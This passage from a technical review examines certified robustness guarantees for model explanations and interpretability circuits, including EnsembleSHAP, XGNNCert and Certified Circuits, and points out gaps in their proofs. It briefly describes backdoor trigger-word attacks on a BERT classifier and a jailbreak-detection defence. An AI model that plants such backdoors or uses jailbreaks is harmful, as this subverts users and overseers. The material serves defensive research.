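- Before the attack, $B$ has the votes of all 21 pairs within the seven, and of 48 pairs among the other sixteen features (six for each feature). $A$ wins by 184 to 69.
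- After the attack, the 21 pairs switch to $A$, and 79 mixed pairs switch to $B$, which wins by 127 to 126.
- The attacker can arrange the mixed pairs so that eleven unaltered features are each in 13 pairs that vote for $B$, while no replaced feature is in more than 12.

So none of the replaced features are in the top eleven. Yet when scores are counted in pairs, the first condition compares 14.2 with 13 and certifies one detection.

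For two labels, leaving $L$ out of the first condition gives a weaker but valid test. After a successful attack, at least $\Delta/2$ of the vote for $B$ must come from subsets containing replaced features, whatever happened to the earlier votes. With more than two labels, a valid guarantee would need a different argument, because the winning label may not have gained any votes.

### How much EnsembleSHAP detects

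Wang and Jia report certified detection rates for three sets of photographs. They treated square patches as features, drew 10,000 subsets per image, each leaving out 95% of the patches, and reported the top 5% of patches. The table gives the average share of replaced patches that the theorem guarantees will be detected.

| Dataset | Ensemble accuracy | 1 patch replaced | Up to 3 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
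| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

All three datasets have at least ten labels, so these figures depend on the invalid step, and the true guarantees may be lower. Even if the proof were right, the one-patch figures would be weak evidence about detection. One patch appears in only 5% of subsets, so replacing it can change the label only if the winning label leads by 10 percentage points or less. The averages cover the whole test set, and many of the certified images are probably immune to one-patch attacks.

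The tests with real attacks do not depend on the theorem. Wang and Jia tested two kinds of attack on 200 texts from each of three datasets, with a BERT language model as the base classifier. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that trigger words later change the prediction. The theorem would not cover this attack, because the attack alters the classifier and inserts words. In the other attack, the attacker replaces words with synonyms until the label changes. The table shows the share of the attacker's words that were among the ten highest-scoring words when the attack succeeded.

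| Attack | Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | EnsembleSHAP | 100% | 93% | 98% |
| Backdoor | Shapley value | 99% | 61% | 94% |
| Synonyms | EnsembleSHAP | 84% | 29% | 53% |
| Synonyms | Shapley value | 86% | 24% | 52% |

EnsembleSHAP was clearly better only for backdoors in long reviews. The synonym attack on IMDb replaced about 14 words per review, so a list of ten could not include them all, and only about a third of the listed words were replacements.

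The comparison favours EnsembleSHAP because Wang and Jia ran the Shapley method on the base classifier to reduce computation, so it explained a different model from the one under attack. Their deletion tests favour EnsembleSHAP for the same reason. Removing the 20% of words ranked most important from unaltered IMDb reviews changed the ensemble's label 70% of the time with EnsembleSHAP and 60% with the best of five further baselines. On SST-2, the best baseline matched EnsembleSHAP at 68%.

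EnsembleSHAP was also tested on a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model to ignore its safety training. The defence flags a prompt as harmful if more than 10% of its random subsets look harmful. EnsembleSHAP's top 20 words included 52% to 88% of the harmful request hidden in the prompt, depending on the type of jailbreak, and the best baseline for each type did about as well.

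### Certified explanations for graphs

*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) certifies the opposite property, that the explanation stays roughly the same. Its method, XGNNCert, applies to graph neural networks, which classify data made of nodes and edges, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. The base explainer scores the edges and selects the $K$ highest-scoring ones. The attacker may add or delete edges, but Li and colleagues assume that the attacker deletes none of the selected ones, because a user would easily notice.

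XGNNCert divides the edges into fixed groups instead of drawing random subsets:

1. A hash function, which turns the numbers of two nodes into a fixed but arbitrary-looking value, assigns every possible edge to one of 70 groups, whether or not the graph contains that edge.
2. Each group gives rise to one subgraph, which contains the graph's actual edges from that group. XGNNCert adds *all possible* edges from about 30% of the other groups as filler.
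3. The classifier labels each subgraph, and the most frequent label wins. The explainer then scores the edges of the subgraphs that voted for this label, and an edge gets a vote from each subgraph in which it ranks near the top. The explanation consists of the $K$ actual edges with the most votes.

The filler does not depend on the input's edges, so adding or deleting an edge affects only the subgraph for that edge's group. An attacker who changes $r$ edges can therefore alter at most $r$ of the 70 subgraphs. Each altered subgraph can move one vote from the winning label to a rival, so the prediction holds if the winning label leads by more than $2r$ votes.

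The same reasoning applies to the edges in the explanation. Fewer than $\ell$ of the original $K$ edges can remain only if at least $K-\ell+1$ rivals overtake the $\ell$-th strongest original edge, so the certificate requires that edge to lead the $(K-\ell+1)$-th strongest rival by more than $2r$ votes. The rivals include the $r$ absent edges with the most votes, because the attacker could insert them. For example, if $K = 6$, $\ell = 2$, the second-strongest selected edge has 20 votes and the fifth-strongest rival has 8, the lead of 12 guarantees that at least two original edges remain after up to five changes. The guarantee holds with certainty because XGNNCert uses all 70 subgraphs rather than estimating the votes.

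On SG+House, a synthetic dataset in which a house-shaped group of edges is the correct explanation, Li and colleagues certified that the explanation would keep at least two of the house's edges under an average of up to 6.2 changes. In their tests, an existing attack that changes two edges altered 7% of the edges XGNNCert selected on SG+House and at most 4% on the other four datasets. The attack altered 48% to 84% of the edges selected by an earlier defence without a guarantee. Without an attack, XGNNCert's explanations in the default setting were slightly less accurate than the original explainer's. On SG+House, 72.5% of its selected edges were correct, compared with 74.0% for the original explainer.

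Much of this stability comes from the filler. An average SG+House graph has about 14 nodes and 16 of roughly 87 possible edges. A subgraph therefore contains about 26 filler edges and, on average, only 0.2 edges that are there because the input has them. An edge can receive about 22 votes, and at most one comes from a subgraph that includes the edge only if the input does. This limits the attacker's influence on the votes, but also the influence of the rest of the graph's structure. Without filler, explanation accuracy fell to 5.3%.

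Without filler, dividing 16 edges among 70 groups leaves at least 54 subgraphs with no edges. These subgraphs are identical, so they cast the same vote and decide the result. The ensemble was still right on 90.0% of SG+House graphs, compared with 90.5% with filler. The classifier can apparently label most graphs from their nodes alone, so it is doubtful that the house's edges explain its predictions, however stable the explanation is.

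### Fixed groups or random subsets?

A certificate from fixed groups needs fewer runs than one from random subsampling and has no failure probability. For classifiers, *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) splits the features into separate groups and trains one model on each, so a changed feature affects only one vote. This method was up to 3,000 times faster than randomised ablation, which can take 100,000 runs per prediction. Its median certified radius was 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 12 on MNIST, compared with 10 on both for randomised ablation. The guarantee also covers tampering with the same features in the training data, because only one model uses each feature.

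Fixed groups gave larger radii even though their worst-case bound is weaker. With 70 groups and a unanimous two-way vote, 35 changes in different groups are enough to produce a tie. If random subsets keep each feature with probability 1/70, the majority still holds after 48 changes, because several changes often fall in the same subset. Fixed groups probably did better in practice because each model could specialise in its own features and no votes were lost to sampling error.

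XGNNCert's grouping also depends on how the user numbers the nodes, although renumbering them does not change the graph. Across five random numberings, the standard deviation of explanation accuracy was 0.7 percentage points on one set of real molecules and 3.7 points on another. The certificate does not cover renumbering. The certificate also requires a base explainer that always returns the same explanation for the same graph, which ruled out the well-known GNNExplainer. Between two runs on the same graph, 37% to 77% of the edges GNNExplainer selected changed, depending on the dataset.

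Fixed groups also work poorly for scoring individual features. If every feature belongs to only one group, EnsembleSHAP's formula gives all the features in a group the same score, either $1/d$ or zero. An analyst could tell which group voted for the attacker's label, but not which of its features the attacker had replaced. XGNNCert can rank edges only because its filler places each possible edge in many subgraphs.

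## How is a circuit certified against changes to its dataset?

Random deletion works on any input made of separate elements, and a concept dataset is a list of photographs or prompts. Anani and colleagues therefore treat circuit discovery as a function that takes the whole dataset as input and returns, for each component of the model, whether it is in or out of the circuit.

The main vision experiments use ResNet-101, and each concept dataset consists of 50 ImageNet photographs of one class. The 3,840 candidate neurons are the feature channels at the outputs of the network's four blocks, where a channel holds the responses of one learned filter across the image. The base algorithm scores every channel on the photographs, for example by its activation or gradient-based relevance, and keeps the top fraction $K$ in each block. At $K = 0.3$ it keeps about 77 of the 256 channels in the first block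 and 614 of the 2,048 in the last. For GPT-2 small, the base algorithm is EAP-IG and the components are the model's 32,491 edges.

### From photographs to votes

The smoothed algorithm deletes each photograph with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ and runs the base algorithm on the rest. The *inclusion probability* of a component $u$, written $p_u$, is the chance that the base algorithm includes $u$ in such a run. Given a threshold $\tau$ of at least one half, the smoothed algorithm decides as follows:

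- The component is *in* if $p_u > \tau$.
- The component is *out* if $1 - p_u > \tau$.
- Otherwise the algorithm abstains.

Suppose 10 of 50 crocodile photographs show a bird, and the bird neuron enters the circuit whenever at least a fifth of the photographs show one. The full dataset just meets this condition, so the base algorithm includes the neuron. At $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, only a little over half of the random subsets meet it, so the smoothed algorithm abstains. If 25 of the photographs showed birds, more than 99% of the subsets would meet the condition, and the neuron would enter the certified circuit. Abstention removes neurons whose selection depends on which photographs a subset contains, but not neurons that respond to something irrelevant in many of the photographs.

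The certified circuit consists of the components certified as in. If these are neurons, the circuit also includes every edge of the model that joins two of them. If they are edges, it also includes the nodes at their ends. The circuit excludes both the components certified as out and those on which the algorithm abstains, but no guarantee covers the abstentions. The circuit doesn't show which excluded components were abstentions, so a researcher who publishes it should list them separately.

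The algorithm decides on each component separately, so the certified circuit may not match any circuit that the base algorithm returned. Suppose two routes lead from the input to a late node, and the base algorithm picks one route on half of the subsets and the other route on the rest. The edge that leaves the late node gets every vote, but neither route gets enough votes, so the certified circuit contains that edge and nothing that leads to it.

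The certified circuit is also usually smaller than the base algorithm's, because unstable components drop out. It can be larger, although Anani and colleagues state that it never is. Suppose the base algorithm keeps 99 of 100 neurons each time and is equally likely to drop any of them. Every neuron then appears in 99% of the circuits, so the certified circuit contains all 100.

### The procedure for 50 photographs

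For vision, Anani and colleagues set $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which gives a radius of 1. They guess "in" or "out" for every neuron from a first batch of random subsets, then discover circuits from 1,000 new subsets to test the guesses. The subsets contain 20 photographs on average and usually between 13 and 27. For a neuron to pass, at least 982 of the 1,000 circuits must agree with its guess.

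Suppose the teeth neuron appears in 990 of the 1,000 circuits, the bird neuron in 520 and a neuron for bicycle wheels in 3. The result is "in" for the teeth neuron, "abstain" for the bird neuron and "out" for the wheel neuron. The wheel neuron passes the test because 997 circuits leave it out.

The 99.9% confidence applies jointly to the enormous number of datasets within one edit of the original, because only estimating the inclusion probabilities on the original dataset involves chance. If a neuron's true share is above the threshold, the limit on what an edit can do is certain.

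### A gap between the theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 in *Certified Circuits* concerns the thresholded decision, $\tilde A^\tau_u$, which is the choice between in, out and abstain. According to the theorem, every component certified on a dataset $\mathcal D$ satisfies

$$\tilde A^\tau_u(\mathcal D') = \tilde A^\tau_u(\mathcal D)$$

for every dataset $\mathcal D'$ within the certified radius. If someone exchanged one photograph and computed the exact inclusion probabilities again, a neuron certified as in should therefore be certified as in once more. The paper's introduction makes the same claim about the whole certified circuit.

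The proof establishes a weaker result. It introduces a second smoothed algorithm that never abstains and follows the majority, so a component is in the circuit if $p_u$ is above one half. The certificate from *RS-Del* then guarantees that this majority decision is the same on $\mathcal D'$ as on $\mathcal D$. On the original dataset, the majority and thresholded decisions agree for every certified component. The proof ends there, and Anani and colleagues describe the result as "exactly the claimed circuit-membership invariance". On the edited dataset, however, the two decisions can differ, because a component can keep its majority and still lose the 95% share it needs for certification.

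If a neuron's inclusion probability is just above 0.95, one substitution can reduce it to 0.55, one addition to 0.57 and one removal to about 0.92. The neuron keeps its majority in all three cases, but a user who recomputed the circuit would have to abstain on it.

This can happen with an ordinary scoring rule. Suppose a base algorithm compares two neurons and keeps the one with the higher mean activation. On each of the 50 photographs, the teeth neuron has an activation of 1 and the bird neuron 0, so the teeth neuron gets every vote. Someone adds a photograph on which the bird neuron has an activation of 100 and the teeth neuron 0. The bird neuron wins on every subset that contains the new photograph, because the teeth neuron's activations add up to at most 50. The teeth neuron wins on the other 60% of subsets. It keeps the majority, as the proof guarantees, but the thresholded decision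 changes from "in" to "abstain", contrary to the theorem.

This conclusion comes from comparing the printed theorem with its proof. Anani and colleagues do not discuss the difference. What the proof does support, at 99.9% confidence, is that on every dataset within the radius

- every component certified as in has an inclusion probability above one half, and
- every component certified as out has an inclusion probability below one half.

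A majority vote on the edited dataset would therefore include all of the first group and none of the second. A recomputed *certified* circuit may lose some members and gain components on which the original procedure abstained. But no edit within the radius can turn a correct "in" into a correct "out", because the two datasets would have to be more than $2r$ edits apart. If they were at most $2r$ edits apart, some intermediate dataset would lie within $r$ edits of both, and the component's inclusion probability on that dataset would have to be both above and below one half.

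The weaker guarantee is enough for a researcher checking whether a neuron's selection depends on one odd photograph, but not for one who expects a colleague with a slightly different dataset to obtain the same certified circuit. Even on identical data, the estimated circuit varies a little with the random subsets. When Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure 40 times for each of 100 ImageNet classes, the average overlap (Jaccard index) between two circuits for the same class was 0.973.

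### How large is the radius for the thresholded decision?

*RS-Del* already supplies a formula for this case, because it lets the user move the decision threshold away from one half. For a component with vote share $\mu$ to stay above $\tau$ after $r$ edits, $\mu - 1 + p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ must exceed $\tau$. The radius is then

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1 + \tau - \mu)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor,$$

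which now depends on each component's own share. Even for a component that appears in every circuit, it cannot exceed $\log \tau / \log p_{\text{del}}$. The table applies this limit to settings from *Certified Circuits*. In the recipient task the model works out which of two people receives something, and in the years task it completes a range of years.

| Experiment | $p_{\text{del}}$ | $\tau$ | Reported radius (valid for the majority decision) | Largest possible radius for the thresholded decision |
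|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient task | 0.95 | 0.90 | 9 | 2 |
| Recipient task, harder version | 0.99 | 0.85 | 42 | 16 |
| Years task | 0.99 | 0.90 | 50 | 10 |
| Years task, tested on prompts with added distractions | 0.99 | 0.95 | 59 | 5 |

A higher threshold increases the reported radius but reduces the other radius, because a higher threshold is easier to miss after an edit. The last column is also optimistic, because a finite sample cannot establish that a component would appear in every circuit. Even if an edge appears in all 1,000 draws, the lower bound on its share is about 0.983 after correcting for 32,491 edges. Using this bound reduces the radius in the last row from 5 to 3.

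In the ImageNet settings, no neuron is guaranteed to keep its thresholded decision under every possible one-photograph edit. But if the edit is a removal, a neuron with a true share above 0.97 stays above 0.95 whichever photograph is removed.

### The same wording in image segmentation

Cohen and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, make abstention part of the procedure that estimates the winner. Their guarantees concern an ideal smoothed classifier that always gives an answer, so the difficulty does not arise. Fischer and colleagues instead build abstention into the definition of the smoothed model, so that it can leave unstable pixels blank. In Theorem 5.1 they claim that every labelled pixel keeps its label under this thresholded model, and in Proposition 1 they extend the claim to the estimated labels.

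The proof of Theorem 5.1 applies the theorem of Cohen and colleagues with the winning share set to $\tau$. That theorem covers only the most frequent label, so the proof has the same gap as the proof for circuits. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also uses the thresholded model and presents a guarantee for every component to which the model assigns a class. The pixel certificates of Anani and colleagues rely directly on Theorem 5.1.

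With Gaussian noise, the gap affects fewer decisions. A change as large as the certified radius can reduce a label's share of the votes from $p$ to $\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right)$. At $\tau = 0.75$, a label with 76% of the votes could fall to 51% and become an abstention. But a label with more than about 91% would stay above 75%, so the theorem holds as worded for the most stable pixels. With random deletion at the ImageNet settings, even a unanimous neuron lacks the margin to stay above the threshold after an addition or a substitution.

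### Order, settings and the size of an edit

Edit distance applies to sequences, but the photographs in a concept dataset have no natural order. Anani and colleagues order them arbitrarily to define the distance, and argue that the choice does not matter because their base algorithms use only statistics that ignore order, such as an average score. Shuffling the dataset does not change the result of such an algorithm, so a user can count edits using the arrangement of the two datasets that gives the fewest. If an algorithm's result depended on the order, its certificate would still be valid, but only for edits that leave the other examples in sequence. A complete shuffle could then count as dozens of edits.

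The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which can be used for unordered collections such as point clouds, might simplify the proof for circuits. It would not increase the radius for arbitrary edits, because the limit for substitutions is already tight.

An edit replaces a complete example. For the language tasks, an example consists of a prompt, an altered version of it, the right answer and a wrong one. Rewriting only the altered prompt in each of ten examples therefore counts as ten edits.

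The certificate also assumes that the model and all the settings, including $K$, stay fixed. Anani and colleagues try a range of values for $K$ and report the one with the highest circuit accuracy. For language, they choose $p_{\text{del}}$ and $\tau$ from nine combinations in the same way. An edit to the evaluation data could change which settings look best. A different $K$ would give a different circuit, and the certificate does not cover that change. The 99.9% confidence also does not account for the search over settings.

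The edits may introduce examples that are malicious, mislabelled or unrelated to the concept, but there can only be a few edits. On ImageNet the certificate covers a change to 1 photograph in 50, whereas a second researcher who collected their own crocodile photographs would probably replace all 50. For the years task, the reported radius reaches 59 of 100 prompts, but this surprisingly high figure depends on what the base algorithm does with no data.

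### Subsets with no examples

With 100 prompts and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$, about 37% of random subsets are empty, another 37% contain exactly one prompt, and only 8% contain three or more.

The formula from *RS-Del* counts empty subsets like any others. Huang and colleagues explicitly include the empty sequence among the possible inputs, and they delete elements independently and never redraw a sample. This works for a classifier, which can return a label for an empty file. It is less clear what circuit discovery should return for an empty dataset, because an average over no scores is undefined.

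The circuit that the base algorithm returns for the empty dataset limits which components the procedure can certify. If an edge is missing from that circuit, it loses at least 37% of the votes and cannot reach a threshold of 0.85 or more. Every edge certified as in must therefore belong to that circuit, and by the same reasoning, every edge certified as out must be absent from it.

Empty subsets also account for most of the large radius. If someone replaces 59 of the 100 prompts, a subset avoids all the replacements with probability $0.99^{59} \approx 0.553$. The guarantee depends on the votes from the subsets that avoid them, and about two thirds of those subsets are empty. The votes from empty subsets stay the same because they contain no prompts to replace.

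Developers might handle an empty subset in several ways. The table shows the consequences for 100 prompts at $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.95$, where the reported radius is 59.

| Result for an empty subset | Consequence |
|---|---|
| No components | The formula holds, but the procedure cannot certify any component as in |
| Every component | The formula holds, but the procedure cannot certify any component as out |
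| A fixed default circuit | The formula holds, but only components of the default can be certified as in |
| A new draw, repeated until the subset has a prompt | The formula does not hold, and the radius for substitutions falls to 33 |
| The circuit from the full dataset | The formula does not hold, and the radius for substitutions falls to 8 |

Drawing again seems harmless, but it gives each prompt more influence. The chance that a subset contains a particular prompt rises from 1% to about 1.6%, because the draws without any prompts no longer count. For a dataset of $N$ prompts, a non-empty subset avoids $r$ replaced ones with probability

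$$\frac{p_{\text{del}}^{\,r} - p_{\text{del}}^{\,N}}{1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,N}},$$

and this replaces $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ in the proof. The radii of 42 and 50 in the other experiments with 99% deletion would fall to 24 and 29. Using the circuit from the full dataset is worse, because an edit then affects the answer for empty subsets as well. The proof can no longer assume that the answers on those draws match.

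Anani and colleagues do not state which rule they used for empty subsets. They mention that heavy deletion can leave subsets of about 0 to 3 images, but only as a reason for poor circuits. Their results offer a weak clue. At 99% deletion, the certified circuit for the years task contains about 1% of the model's edges and gives the right answer on every test prompt of the same kind as those in the concept dataset. It could hardly do so if it came from an arbitrary default circuit, but the results would fit either a rule that returns every component, which preserves the reported radius, or a rule that draws again, which does not. The paper's ICML page, which links to their public code, does not mention the rule either. Anyone relying on the three largest radii in the table of settings would first need to check how the code treats empty subsets.

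Empty subsets are not a problem for the main vision results, because at 60% deletion the chance of deleting all 50 photographs is less than one in a hundred billion. They become a problem when users try to get larger radii from small datasets. At 95% deletion, which gives a radius of 11, about 7.7% of subsets of 50 photographs are empty, which alone exceeds the 5% of dissenting votes that the threshold allows. With 1,000 photographs, even 99% deletion leaves only about 4 subsets in 100,000 empty.

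### Running time

Running a discovery algorithm a thousand times could take too long to be practical, but storing the scores for each photograph and reusing them can make certification much faster. Anani and colleagues timed both approaches for one ImageNet class on ResNet-101 with a single RTX 4090 graphics card. One ordinary run took 1.0 seconds. Certification took 1,007 seconds when they reran the whole algorithm for each subset, and 2.4 seconds when they reused the stored scores.

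Running the network takes nearly all the time, and a neuron's score on one photograph does not depend on the others, so the faster version runs the network only once per photograph. The scores form a table with 50 rows, one per photograph, and 3,840 columns, one per neuron. To find the circuit for a random subset, the program adds up or averages the rows for that subset's photographs and picks the neurons with the highest results. The statistical tests at the end take about 0.2 seconds.

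In Anani and colleagues' measurements, running time grows slowly with the number of draws, from 1.0 seconds for 100 draws to 1.6 for 500 and 2.4 for 1,000, though they describe it as independent of the number of draws in practice. Each extra draw takes about 1.6 milliseconds, so 10,000 draws would take roughly 16 seconds.

This method suits any base algorithm that scores each example separately and then adds or averages the scores. Activation and relevance scores qualify. EAP-IG should too, since it combines separate estimates for each prompt. With 100 prompts and 32,491 edges, it needs a table of only 3.2 million numbers. However, the published timings cover only ResNet-101.

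Storing scores does not work for ACDC, an automated method that removes edges from a model one at a time. Whether ACDC removes an edge depends on which edges it has already removed, and those depend on the examples in the subset, so it would need a complete run for every subset. If one run took ten minutes, a thousand would take about a week on one machine, although a user could spread them across several.

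Stored scores also allow an exhaustive check of some edits. Removing each of the 50 photographs in turn requires 50 new circuits, and removing every possible pair requires 1,225, which would take about two seconds at the measured speed. This check covers the original discovery algorithm instead of the smoothed one and has no failure probability. It cannot cover additions or substitutions, because the number of possible new photographs is practically unlimited.

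## What does a stability certificate leave unproved, and which other guarantees cover it?

Suppose a circuit discovery algorithm ignores its input and always returns the same 100 neurons. On 1,000 random subsets of the crocodile photographs, each of those neurons gets all 1,000 votes and the rest get none, so the procedure certifies 100 neurons as in the circuit and 3,740 as out, without abstaining on any. The certificate is correct, because no edit to the photographs could change the result. But the circuit has nothing to do with crocodiles, and the algorithm would return the same one for photographs of bicycles.

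Some of the gradient-based attribution maps came close to this. They had an almost constant grid pattern and some of the highest certification rates. An easy precaution is to certify a circuit for an unrelated concept and compare the two. Some overlap is expected, since many concepts rely on the same detectors for edges and textures, but near-identical circuits would suggest that the original circuit isn't specific to its concept.

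A stability certificate does not rule out bias. For example, an algorithm that scores neurons by raw activation will, on every subset, favour any neuron that responds strongly to all photographs. Votes across subsets measure how much the result varies with the sample, so they cannot reveal an error that every subset shares.

Spurious features can be stable for the same reason. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) gives an example using the lasso, a form of linear regression that selects variables by setting many coefficients to exactly zero. In a simulation with two relevant variables, the ordinary lasso tended to select a third, irrelevant one. This can happen when the relevant variables predict an irrelevant one too well, and subsampling the data does not remove that relationship. Randomly varying the penalty on each variable helped keep the third variable out.

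### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may also explain a behaviour equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. On average, they found 535.8 consistent ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total.

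As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

These counts treat two circuits that differ by a single edge as different explanations, so they may overstate the problem. The networks are also tiny. In a larger one, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, so we don't know whether the problem is as severe there.

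Unanimous votes do not rule out competing circuits. An algorithm with a fixed rule for choosing among the 85 XOR circuits would return the same one every time and get a perfect certificate, and an algorithm with a different rule could get a perfect certificate for a different circuit. If the choice depended on the sample instead, the votes would split and the procedure would abstain on the components that differ, so abstentions can be a sign of competing circuits.

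This is a problem for someone who wants to know how the network computes XOR, and choosing the smallest circuit did not solve it in these experiments. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network's behaviour, because any circuit that works is enough for that. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make identical predictions.

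### Why instability still counts

Stability is still important. Adrian, Soloff and Willett (2024), in *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*, call it a necessary condition for trusting a procedure that selects a model from data, and the same argument applies to circuits. The network does not change when a researcher swaps one photograph for another. If the swap removes a neuron from the circuit, the neuron was there partly because of that photograph. A claim that the neuron helps the network recognise crocodiles then rests on weak evidence, even if it is true.

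The existence of several valid circuits weakens this argument a little, because two different results may both be valid. Instability therefore does not prove that either is wrong, but it does show that there was no good reason to present one of them as *the* circuit. Some instability also reflects real differences between inputs, as with the edges in GPT-2 small whose causal effects varied from prompt to prompt. A failed certificate is therefore a reason to investigate the result. A successful one only removes the objection that the result is unstable.

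### Circuits checked by a verifier

Whether a circuit is faithful is a separate question. Anani and colleagues measure the accuracy of their certified circuits on test data, but the certificate does not cover that accuracy. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit's output stays close to the model's. (ICLR 2026 lists the paper as *Provable Guarantees for Automated Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*.)

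They use a neural network verifier, a program that can prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a continuous region. To apply it to circuits, they join the full model to a copy of the circuit and ask the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. This allows three kinds of guarantee:

- **Input robustness.** The components outside the circuit have fixed activations, such as zero. For every input within a small distance of the reference inputs, the circuit's output differs from the model's by at most a tolerance $\delta$.
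- **Patching robustness.** The inputs to the circuit are the reference inputs themselves. The difference stays within $\delta$ whichever activations the excluded components take, provided the model could produce those activations on some input in a chosen region.
- **Minimality.** The circuit contains no unnecessary components, in one of several senses.

A toy network shows why minimality has several senses. It takes inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and outputs the XOR of six components, $v_1$ to $v_6$. $v_1$ copies $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ each copy $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ each compute $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ is always zero. The duplicates cancel, so the output is $x_2$.

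The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ also outputs $x_2$. Removing any one component breaks it, but removing both $v_2$ and $v_3$ leaves $v_1$, which works alone. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ passes a stricter test because no smaller part of it works, but it is still larger than $\{v_1\}$. Five circuits in this network pass the stricter test, so minimality in that sense does not make an explanation unique. Even the smallest circuit would not be unique if the network had two more copies of $v_1$. The added copies would cancel each other and leave the output unchanged, but each of the three copies would work alone.

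To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and try to remove one component at a time, keeping each removal that passes verification. They prove that the resulting circuit passes the stricter test if adding components to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. That property holds when the circuit has to meet both robustness guarantees, the patching region contains the input region, and the model could produce any mixture of activations from different inputs. Real networks will rarely meet the last condition exactly, because the activations in later layers depend on those in earlier ones.

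The table compares ordinary searches with the verified one, using 100 batches of inputs per dataset and one circuit per batch. The percentages show how many circuits from ordinary searches met the guarantee. The last two columns come from the input-robustness experiment.

| Dataset | Ordinary circuits robust to input changes | Robust to patching changes (zero / mean activations) | Average size, ordinary / verified | Seconds per circuit, ordinary / verified |
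|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 46.4% / 33.3% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 58.0% / 55.7% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 / 612 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 38.0% / 40.5% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 / 991 |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 57.1% / 63.3% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 |

The verified circuits always met the guarantee, but only because the search rejects any removal the verifier cannot confirm. The more informative result is that ordinary circuits often failed even though the verified ones were only slightly larger.

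The main limitation is scale. The experiments cover only small vision networks of the kind used in verification competitions, not language models. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

A verified circuit may also be unstable. It depends on the reference inputs, and nothing guarantees that another batch would give a similar circuit. The verified circuits on CIFAR-10 varied in size, with a mean of 19 components and a standard deviation of about 10. A researcher could in principle use the verified search as the base algorithm of a subsampling certificate, but at the CIFAR-10 speed, a thousand runs would take about 34 days on one machine.

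### Testing claims about circuits

For larger models, statistical tests are more practical than proofs. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three strict tests:

- The *equivalence* test compares the scores of the circuit and the model on random examples of the task. The null hypothesis is that each outperforms the other about half the time, to within 10 percentage points.
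- The *independence* test removes the circuit and checks whether the scores of the remaining network are statistically independent of the full model's. If they are not, the circuit has missed something relevant to the task.
- The *minimality* test adds random paths to the circuit and measures the effect of removing an edge from one of them. An edge of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing these presumably useless ones.

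Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from models built to contain a known circuit, and these passed all three tests. The other four were discovered in trained models. Two of these were in toy models: the circuit for continuing a repeated sequence passed independence and minimality, and the circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, for the recipient and years tasks, failed all three tests. The researchers could remove about half the edges of the years circuit, and a fifth of those of the recipient circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

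These circuits were still much better than chance. In a more lenient test, the two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The constant circuit of 100 neurons would very probably fail such a test, even against random circuits of its own size.

A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test finds no significant evidence against it, which may only mean that the researcher tried too few examples. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real difference. With a subsampling certificate, too few draws lead to abstention, so a lack of data never helps a component to pass. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scored far above the model on half the examples and far below it on the rest would pass.

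### Counting false inclusions

A researcher may also want to know how many components of a circuit do not belong there. Statisticians had a partial answer to this question for variable selection long before certified circuits. The stability selection of Meinshausen and Bühlmann runs a selection algorithm on many random halves of a dataset and keeps the variables selected in at least a share $\tau$ of the runs. This is almost the same procedure as certifying a circuit, but the guarantee is different. If the algorithm selects $q$ of $p$ variables on average, the expected number $V$ of irrelevant variables that it keeps satisfies

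$$\mathbb{E}(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\tau - 1)\,p}.$$

Meinshausen and Bühlmann write the threshold as $\pi$. With $p = 1{,}000$, $q = 50$ and $\pi = 0.9$, the bound is $2{,}500/800 \approx 3.1$.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in a version by Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, who split the data into two halves, run the algorithm on both, and repeat this with many random splits:

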